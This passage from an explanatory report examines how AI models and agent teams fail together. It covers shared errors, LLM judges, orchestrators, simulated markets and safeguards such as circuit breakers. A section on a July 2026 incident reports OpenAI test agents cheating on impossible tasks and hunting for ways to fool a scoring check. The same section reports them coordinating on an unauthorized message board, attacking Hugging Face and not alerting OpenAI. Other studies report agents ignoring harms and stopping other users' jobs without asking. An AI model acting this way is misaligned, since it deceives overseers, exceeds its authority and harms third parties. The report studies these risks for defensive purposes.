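In two rankings, the average pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would produce. In the first, which covered 71 models and had three wrong answers per question, the average pair agreed on 60 percent of the questions they both missed, compared with a third for random guessing. In the second, which covered 349 models and mostly used questions with ten possible answers, the average pair agreed on 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

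Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, by about two percentage points in the smaller ranking and seven in the larger one. In the larger ranking, a shared basic design added about eight points. More accurate models also had more of their wrong answers in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Even if better models' mistakes overlap more, the models don't necessarily fail together more often, because they also make fewer mistakes. If two models each miss 40 percent of questions and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 16 percent. Two models that each miss 5 percent can't both miss more than 5 percent, even if all their mistakes coincide.

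*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it compared missed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000. If the models had been guessing, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer to each question. The actual share ranged from about 23 percent to 100 percent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent received none. But good recruiters should agree somewhat, since an applicant who can't do the job should fail at all 20 firms. The simulation therefore doesn't show how many applicants the models rejected by mistake.

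### Hard questions or similar models?

Shared wrong answers are weaker evidence of a shared flaw than they seem, because some questions have one wrong answer so tempting that most people who miss the question choose it. Suppose 70 percent choose that answer and 15 percent choose each of the other two wrong answers. Two test takers choosing independently at those rates would agree on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54 percent, of the questions they both missed, which is close to the 60 percent in the smaller ranking.

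Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raised this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and tested it on the same two rankings. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both studies.) They used a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how tempting each wrong answer is. When they accounted for these differences, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

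The method can also hide real similarity, because it uses the models' own results to estimate how hard each question is. If all the models get a question wrong because they share a weakness, the question just looks hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, which estimated whether people earned more than $50,000. When the researchers compared the forests only with one another, their errors seemed unrelated. The similarity appeared once they added other kinds of programs that made different mistakes. OpenAI's language models also looked unrelated until the researchers added models from other companies.

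Jo and colleagues concluded that the data from the smaller ranking were not enough to settle the question. In the larger one, they found some similarity between the models that difficulty did not explain. The models grouped more by developer and family than by the subjects they were good at.

When all the models a company relies on fail on the same case, what the company should do depends on the cause. A model with different training may catch an error that comes from a shared blind spot, but it will probably not help with a question that is hard for everyone, which a human reviewer might also miss.

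*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. These correlations do not by themselves show that the models make the same mistakes, because the outcome of an event affects every forecaster's error. If three people give heads a 50 percent chance on every coin toss, their errors are perfectly correlated, though none of them has made a mistake. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes during training.

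### Does a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

Companies often use one language model to check another's work. The check fails when both accept the same false claim, because nobody sees a disagreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, wrote the chance of this as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the result for independent models, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate models.

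| False claims each model accepts | Correlation between errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download. The correlations they measured averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They trained a simple classifier to read a verdict from each model's internal activity, and calculated the correlations from those verdicts rather than from the models' written answers.

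In the table, a modest gain in accuracy helps more than switching to another family. The real results favored switching even less. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, the correlation was again lower across families, but pairs from different families both accepted a slightly higher share of false claims (8.9 percent) than pairs from the same family (8.4 percent).

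A company that wants to measure how often its own agents make the same mistakes usually has no set of correct answers to compare against. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking the models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they have certainly shared a mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, neither contradicts itself, and the check does not detect their mistake.

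Adding more AI checkers helps less than their number suggests because their errors are correlated. According to Gorbett and colleagues, Kohli (2026) found that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Under the variance formula for an average of correlated errors, a correlation of about 0.44 would reduce nine votes to two. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models also tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

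Agents are most likely to fail together when they run on the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. When both agents ran on the same mid-sized Mistral model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. If two agents each failed independently on 20 percent of tasks, that figure would be 11 percent.

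Some tasks were presumably harder than others, which would strengthen the link between any two agents' failures. But the link weakened when the researchers gave the second agent a different model, which suggests that the shared model was part of the cause. Using a model from another company did not weaken the link further, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that it would.

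### Similar traders in a simulated market

Agents that trade in the same market can also affect one another through prices. Ross and colleagues, whose simulated market went wrong when all the AI traders received the same misleading comments, first tested whether language models trade alike when they don't interact. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the asset's true value relative to its price, the recent price trend, the size of price swings and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and its answers were averaged.

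They then split each model's trading into two parts. The first is the response to mispricing, such as buying an asset worth $120 because it sells for $100, which pushes the price toward the true value. The second is everything else, which might include responses to a rising trend or an analyst's opinion. The researchers removed the first part and compared the second.

The remaining behavior was more similar between more capable models. The researchers measured capability with a general test of knowledge and reasoning and, separately, with users' ratings. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 58 percent of the variation in similarity between pairs when the researchers used the test, and 48 percent when they used the ratings. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

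Because the models are similar, averaging any number of them could not bring the variance of their remaining behavior below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Averaging a thousand of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent models.

However, the leftover behavior is not necessarily a mistake, because a price trend or an analyst's view can be a good reason to trade. The better models may have been more alike because they all used this information sensibly. Seven models also make only 21 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them.

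The finding about companies is particularly weak because only three of the study's 21 pairs can have come from the same company. The study compared seven models, but its appendix lists eight, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and removing any one of them leaves three such pairs. Kim and colleagues compared far more pairs and did find that models from the same company were more alike. Ross and colleagues also used mostly the companies' smaller models, so their results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

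The simulated market had one asset, whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Each market used only one AI model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding AI traders with accurate information improved pricing, most of all with Gemini, which placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value. The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times.

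In the next experiment, which was run three times per version, every agent saw eight market comments each round. Ordinary comments that pointed in different directions did no harm, and in a market with only AI traders, every order moved the price toward the true value. The misleading comments told the agents to distrust their estimate of the asset's value and trade on a lower one. With these comments, 68 percent of Gemini's orders moved the price in the right direction, as did 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's. Because so many orders pushed the price the wrong way, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline.

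This experiment shows how much damage shared bad information can do, but it provides less evidence about the effect of using similar models. Every agent received the same comments, and no market combined different models, so we cannot tell whether a mixture would have resisted them better. There were also no human traders for comparison, and people might have followed the same advice. In a real market, comments are rarely unanimous, and a trader who knows better can profit by betting against the crowd.

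Nobody can yet check these results against a real market dominated by AI traders, because AI-driven investing does not have a major share of market activity (Klement 2026, *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, an investment newsletter).

### Can similar agents choose to differ?

Similar agents would be less of a problem if they could act differently from one another when acting alike leads to worse results. Some people in the two-road game did this by avoiding the road they expected others to take. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly with 16 language models and 301 people in the United States.

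They asked 12 simple questions, such as naming a city, a color or a letter of the alphabet. One group could give any valid answer. A second group earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. People could win a dollar, while the models were only told they would receive a reward. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

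| | Any answer would do | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column shows how similar the answers are by default. The other two show how much people and models change their answers when they are rewarded for agreeing or differing. Both responded to the rewards, but the models' answers were much more similar to begin with.

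The models' similarity helped when the goal was to give matching answers. The number 1 made up 6 percent of their answers when they were asked for any positive number, but 79 percent when they tried to match each other. Agents like these could be good at choosing the same file format or meeting place without talking to each other.

Copies of the same model were much worse at making different choices. Gemma 3 27B matched its own copy 93 percent of the time when rewarded for differing, about as often as in the other two groups. DeepSeek R1 did best, matching its copy 11 percent of the time. Pairs of different models came fairly close to the human result.

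The models seemed to understand the task, and often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but two copies that reason in the same way can reach the same obscure answer. Two identical agents with no randomness will always match, however well they reason, whereas two agents that each pick a letter of the alphabet at random will match only once in 26 tries on average.

The models also had many answers to choose from. When the researchers asked them to list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, two copies matched 12 percent of the time, less than half the rate when they were simply trying to differ but well above the human rate.

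The models' response to the rewards is harder to measure because the instructions told them to think thoroughly when there was a reward, but not when any answer would do. When the researchers later added that instruction to the no-reward condition for the models still available, copies matched 45 percent of the time instead of 57 percent. So some of the apparent effort to differ may have come from longer thinking. The models still matched far more often than people did.

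Choosing the same color is not a mistake, and how much harm acting alike does depends on the setting. Ballestero and colleagues calculated an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both agents read the applicants' CVs, 69 percent of each firm's new employees are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, the figure is 73 percent. Using different documents brings a worthwhile gain, but both results are well above the 50 percent that random hiring would produce.

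### Evidence from systems in use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) warned that agents built on the same model or using the same tools might fail together, though it added that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". The assessment is credible because more than 100 experts contributed to the report. But limited evidence does not show that the failures are rare. Companies seldom publish their agents' errors or say which model made a decision, so outsiders would have trouble recognizing a common cause.

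*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real decisions since then. It uses records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games, and a program for each position either recommended them or didn't, based on how they played.

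Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendations. Applicants received no recommendations more often than they would have if the programs' decisions had been independent. The researchers also had the vendor score about 900 applicants for many more positions. Based on those scores, an applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of receiving no recommendations below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Every applicant in this sample would have passed at least 52 of the 495 programs.

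Some of this pattern comes from shared information. The vendor stored game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against a person at every employer. A few employers also used exactly the same program.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, an applicant's chance of hearing back from nobody was about what it would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues took this as a sign that the shared vendor caused the pattern at pymetrics. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the fictional applicants were meant to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who decide separately will tend to reject the same people. Jo and colleagues raised the same difficulty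 about hard test questions.

The screening programs were also much simpler than today's AI agents. Research on language models outside artificial tests is newer, and its results are mixed. According to Ballestero and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found signs in the cryptocurrency market that access to generative AI had made behavior more alike. Houser and colleagues found that language models evaluated CVs more similarly than human resources professionals did. But Imas and colleagues found no evidence that negotiations were more alike when AI agents took part.

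Financial regulators' concerns are so far about what might happen. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI trading agents could make price swings worse if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that such agents could also threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

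Researchers still lack ways to detect correlated failures early. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warned that the failures of connected agents could become correlated in unanticipated ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the earlier paper's call for ways to detect such failures, and says that no single party can put the necessary measures in place. For example, a bank can see that its own trading agent has started selling, but it can't see that agents at a dozen other banks have read the same report and decided to sell too.

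## Is a team of AI agents safer or more fragile with one agent in charge?

A company that runs a team of AI agents can put one of them in charge. This agent, called an *orchestrator*, divides a task among the others and combines their results. It can catch their mistakes, especially if it sees more than one version of the same work. But its own mistakes can reach the whole team, and the experiments on team structure described here did not test what happens then.

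### How an orchestrator works

The orchestrator reads the user's request, splits it into parts and writes instructions for each subordinate. The subordinates work on their parts, often at the same time, and send back reports. The orchestrator compares the reports, asks for more work if something is missing, and merges them into one answer. The orchestrator's designer decides whether it merges reports by majority vote or by its own judgment, whether it can overrule a subordinate, and when it should stop.

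*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from financial analysis. One subordinate agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

Each agent works in its own conversation and does not see the others' reasoning. A subordinate learns about the request only through its instructions and the team's shared files, and it passes on what it learns through its report. Some information gets lost in each direction. An agent working alone avoids this because it can look back at what it has read and done.

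### One wrong assumption and ten reports

Suppose a company wants to raise its prices by 4 percent and asks an orchestrator whether its ten customer contracts allow this. Each contract permits increases up to the rate of inflation. The orchestrator takes the inflation rate from an outdated web page and tells all ten subordinate agents that it is 4 percent, when it is actually 2 percent.

Each of the ten subordinates correctly understands its contract, finds the inflation clause and reports that the increase is allowed. The orchestrator looks for disagreement, finds none and tells the company that ten separate checks support the increase, so the company goes ahead and breaks all ten contracts.

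The ten agents' reports are good evidence about the contracts, because each agent read a contract itself, but they are no evidence about inflation, because all ten repeated the orchestrator's figure.

Now suppose each agent looks up inflation itself and independently gets it wrong 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 40 percent, but a wrong report will probably disagree with the others, which gives the orchestrator a reason to check. Real agents would not be this independent, since similar models may well choose the same outdated page.

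A subordinate agent could still catch the orchestrator's mistake if, for example, one customer's file contains a recent letter that mentions 2 percent inflation. But the agent may treat the orchestrator's figure as settled because it came with the instructions, or it may be unable to report the conflict because the orchestrator asked only for a yes or no.

### Errors from below and errors from above

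Kim and colleagues compared team structures using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The lead author is not the Kim who led the study of shared wrong answers.) Each team had the same tools as a single agent and about the same total computing budget. Some teams had an orchestrator. In others, the agents debated as equals. In the rest, the agents worked separately and their answers were joined without being compared. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

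| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team that debates | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |

On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands to a computer, an orchestrator lowered the success rate from 34 to 28 percent.

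Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study different sources at the same time, but in Minecraft each step depends on the one before. One Minecraft team used one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, though only the third was necessary. The messages between them used computing budget that a single agent could have spent on the task.

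Overall, teams with an orchestrator succeeded about as often (46.3 percent of the time) as debating teams (47.7 percent) and single agents (46.6 percent). These averages seem to cover only the first four tasks in the table. Separate agents did clearly worse, at 37 percent.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much errors grew in each structure, with a single agent as 1. The figure was 4.4 with an orchestrator, 7.8 with debate and 17.2 for separate agents. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the text the agents produced. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

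An orchestrator catches some kinds of errors better than others. Agents in teams with an orchestrator left out necessary information at a rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 16 to 25 percent for single agents. Contradictions were also less common. Calculation errors fell less, from between 21 and 24 percent to 18 percent. An orchestrator can compare several reports and notice that one lacks a fact or contradicts another, but it usually has to redo a calculation to find a mistake in it.

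The fixed budget limits how far these results apply, because companies often use teams to do more work than one agent could. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

The earlier paper *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six team designs, each with one faulty agent, on programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging other models' answers. The faulty agent either had its role rewritten so that it would make hidden mistakes or had errors inserted into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in teams with a higher-level agent, 10.5 percent in teams of equals, and 23.7 percent in chains where each agent passed its work to the next. The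 models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old, so the ranking is more useful than the exact figures.

The researchers think the higher-level agent helped because it saw several versions of an answer. In one design, two agents debated and a third judged, and only one of the debaters was faulty. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, so the next agent had no other version to compare it with. Much of the apparent benefit of having one agent in charge may therefore come from having a second answer to compare.

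The faulty agent also never made the final decision in these teams, so the experiment shows how well a team can handle a subordinate's error, but not what happens when the agent in charge is wrong. The closest test by Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research. For all three companies' models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subordinates did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subordinates. But a weak orchestrator doesn't necessarily give every agent the same false information.

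Suppose ten subordinate agents each get their part of a job wrong 10 percent of the time. An orchestrator catches and corrects 60 percent of these errors, which cuts the subordinates' error rate to 4 percent, but sometimes its own instructions are wrong and spoil all ten parts.

| | No orchestrator | Instructions wrong in 2% of jobs | Instructions wrong in 10% of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong parts | 1.0 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
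| Chance that all ten parts are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 2% | 10% |

In this example, the orchestrator reduces the average number of errors if its instructions are wrong in fewer than about 6 percent of jobs, but even then it makes a complete failure far more likely. That makes it worth using if people can repair a failed job afterward, but not if the ten parts are payments that nobody can reverse.

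### Who checks the finished work?

A manager agent can divide a task sensibly and still leave nobody responsible for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team in which a manager agent split the work among eight coding agents. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each combination about 30 times.

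One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test records were sepsis cases, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, which is over the $100,000 limit for 100 patients. The agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

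With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than about 5 with the other two models.

The second job was to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator who tested only single agents would not have known what to expect from the teams, and a team that did well on one job could do badly on another.

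Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix it. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent.

Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

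That link is statistical and depends on another AI model's reading of the agents' records. The researchers told this model how many cases each program had missed, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Keeping to an assigned task is often right, since a coder that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can cause new faults. But a system may miss a sepsis case because of how several correct-looking parts fit together, and no agent is assigned to check that fit.

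The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows the average change in sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 13 (possibly due to chance) |
| Manager writes a safety document for the team | 15 |
| Manager makes one coder the safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead together | 32 |
| Use a single agent instead of a team | 24 |

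The safety lead had to make sure the complete program met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, although they did not test more. This would explain why it added to the lead's effect. Neither change alone was reliable with every model. Combining them was the most reliable option in both tasks, though with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap in the news task.

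Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The basic team already had an agent in charge, and requiring coders to report concerns to it did not reliably help either. A reporting rule does little if no one runs the test that would reveal a problem.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for dubious purposes such as evading sanctions. Teams of the older Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, and adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command removed the gap. Most newer models had smaller gaps even without the ethics lead. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models might behave differently.

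### One agent for everyone or one agent each

These teams all worked for a single client. When agents work for different people, someone also has to decide whose request comes first. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served all the users to teams in which each user had a separate agent. The single agent received every request and acted on it directly. It had no subordinates, so it was not an orchestrator.

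The 77 scenarios covered four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers tried to get their fixes into a software release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups shared a food order or a booking. The table shows two Claude models' results as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, able to send messages |
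|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user always had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The central agent honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing test, many agents in large teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16. Some agents based on other companies' models instead stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher overall, despite the harm to those users.

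At the clinic, the necessary information often reached an agent that didn't act on it. Some patients gave their details over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had all the urgent facts by the end.

Messages did not always help either. Opus 5's clinic teams did better without them (81 percent) than with them (about 70 percent), probably because the agents could already share what they knew through the patients' notes.

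In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it had the request in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it ordered.

Putting an agent in charge solved some of these problems. In the computing test, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the single central agent when they had a lead instructed to rank jobs by value. In the software test, agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the release manager's priorities, although Sonnet 5's agents also had to be told to drop the last fix.

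At the clinic, giving every agent clearer instructions raised the success rate to 95 percent with Opus 5 and 92 percent with Sonnet 5, both above the central agent's results. These comparisons favor the teams, since clearer instructions might also have improved the central agent's results.

When the researchers reran failed group orders and let only a lead agent place the order, this worked no better than a plain rerun. A rule that blocked the order until the agent placing it had read its messages worked better, fixing 73 percent of Opus 5's failed cases and 62 percent of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46 and 30 percent for a plain rerun.

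A central agent is therefore most useful when nobody is setting priorities. It helps less when agents act before reading each other's messages. These tests also did not cover a central agent that is wrong about which job is most urgent, an error that could misdirect the whole group's resources.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well agents running its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined its investigation.

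OpenAI put no agent in charge of the group. Discoveries and goals spread between peers, but some agents soon appointed themselves coordinators. METR estimates that one of them sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

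The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found their answers. A published paper about the test had led them to believe this, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they had quickly found a way to cheat that gave them the expected answer. They then spent days looking for ways to fool the nonexistent check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that none of this improved their scores.

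This error resembles the wrong inflation figure, but it could spread without an orchestrator. Agents that arrived later could learn about the supposed check from those already on the board. Hundreds of agents acting on the same belief did not make it more likely to be true, because it came from the same paper.

The agents influenced one another's behavior too. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that recognized the attack was outside its task but continued, noting "peers doing it". Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Diffusion of responsibility may partly explain this, but the agents were also trying to cheat, and telling OpenAI would probably have ended the attempt.

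OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, others argued against particular tactics, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication came from multi-agent training, in which models could delegate work to other agents and talk with them. It also says that agents adopted goals from one another and were not careful enough about whom they worked with. Training an agent to follow an orchestrator could plausibly make it more willing to obey a stranger on a message board, though OpenAI does not claim this. The company is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

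The agents were also very similar. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that one internal model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Greenblatt and two other investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, so their counts are approximate.

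An official orchestrator might have told OpenAI that many of the tasks were impossible, or it might have passed the false belief to every agent on the first day. Either way, OpenAI would have had one obvious agent to watch and, if necessary, switch off.

Activity on the message board fell sharply after many agents' runs ended around the start of July 12. Those agents included every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, but so many others stopped at the same time that nobody can tell how much the coordinators mattered. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board in early July when it rebuilt the service the agents were using, though the staff leading that work did not know the board existed. The agents had made a new one by July 8.

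## Which safeguards limit joint failures, and what do they cost?

The simplest way to limit a joint failure is to pause all the agents briefly, as the Chicago exchange did for five seconds during the flash crash. Other safeguards spread agents' actions over time, make the agents less alike, or keep people ready to take over. Each safeguard addresses only some causes of joint failure, and most add delay or expense.

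### Pauses in US share trading

On May 31, 2012, the SEC approved "limit up-limit down" rules to deal with sudden price moves like those of the flash crash, according to the *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan* from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The rules began as a trial and became permanent in 2019.

Trades in a share must stay within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 percent either way for most large companies' shares and 10 percent for most others. If a large company's share has averaged $25, nobody can trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest asking price falls to $23.75, buyers have 15 seconds to accept those offers. Trading continues if they do, or if the sellers cancel. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and may add another five, according to the LULD Plan's website.

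The band moves with the average price, so a share can still fall a long way, but it has to do so in steps.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 of these 15-second waits during the year. Only 10,763, or 11 percent, led to a pause, about 43 per trading day. The committee, whose members represent the exchanges and FINRA, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. But these counts can't show how many pauses prevented a crash and how many only delayed trading.

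### August 24, 2015

Trading-halt rules worked poorly on August 24, 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products. Each product averaged about four halts, or roughly 20 minutes without trading. Most of these products are funds that own a basket of assets and trade like a single share.

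Some exchange-traded funds also traded far below the value of their holdings, SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Traders normally close such a gap by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds, which requires current share prices and the ability to trade both. If some of the shares are paused, traders have to guess what the fund is worth, and if the fund itself is paused, they can't buy it however cheap it looks. Cautious traders therefore stay out or demand a bigger discount.

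It is less certain how much the halts added to the trouble. According to The Trade, a preliminary SEC study concluded that trading rules and opening procedures made the volatility worse. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, describes the study's conclusions as purely factual, with little conjecture and no policy recommendations. The falling market would have caused both halts and discounts anyway, so finding them together is weak evidence that the halts caused the discounts.

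Pausing connected markets together would avoid some of this problem, because no fund would trade while the shares it holds were paused. But it would also stop trading in shares that had nothing wrong with them.

### Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task

Pausing an AI agent may interrupt a task partway through, whereas when an exchange pauses trading in a share, each trade has either happened or not. If the agent has cancelled a customer's old insurance but not yet bought the new policy, a pause leaves the customer worse off than either finishing or never starting. A sensible pause would let the agent complete steps that belong together before stopping.

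Stopping an orchestrator may leave its subordinates running without supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends that an orchestrator pass any shutdown signal to the agents it started. As a backstop, it suggests that every agent expire after a set time. It also recommends saving the state of long tasks so that operators can go back to the last good point. Going back can restore a file, but it can't undo the effects of an email that somebody has already read.

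Circuit breakers, like the monitoring that Nagaraj and Lee criticize, don't help when nobody can intercept an irreversible action, so the remedy has to come before the action. For example, Reid and colleagues propose compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market transaction, and cooling-off periods before a deal becomes final. These delays make harmful actions easier to stop, but they also slow down all the harmless ones.

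For shared resources, Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that first slow agents down and stop them all only if that fails. They want the trigger levels kept secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. The US price bands are public, which helps traders plan but may encourage them to sell before a pause begins.

### Random delays

When a pause ends, all the agents can restart at once and cause a new rush. Random delays prevent this. For example, many electric car owners set their cars to charge when a cheap night rate begins, so thousands of chargers could switch on in the same second. In Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 normally require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time before they change how much power they draw. The wait is up to ten minutes by default but can be extended to 30, and the owner can skip it.

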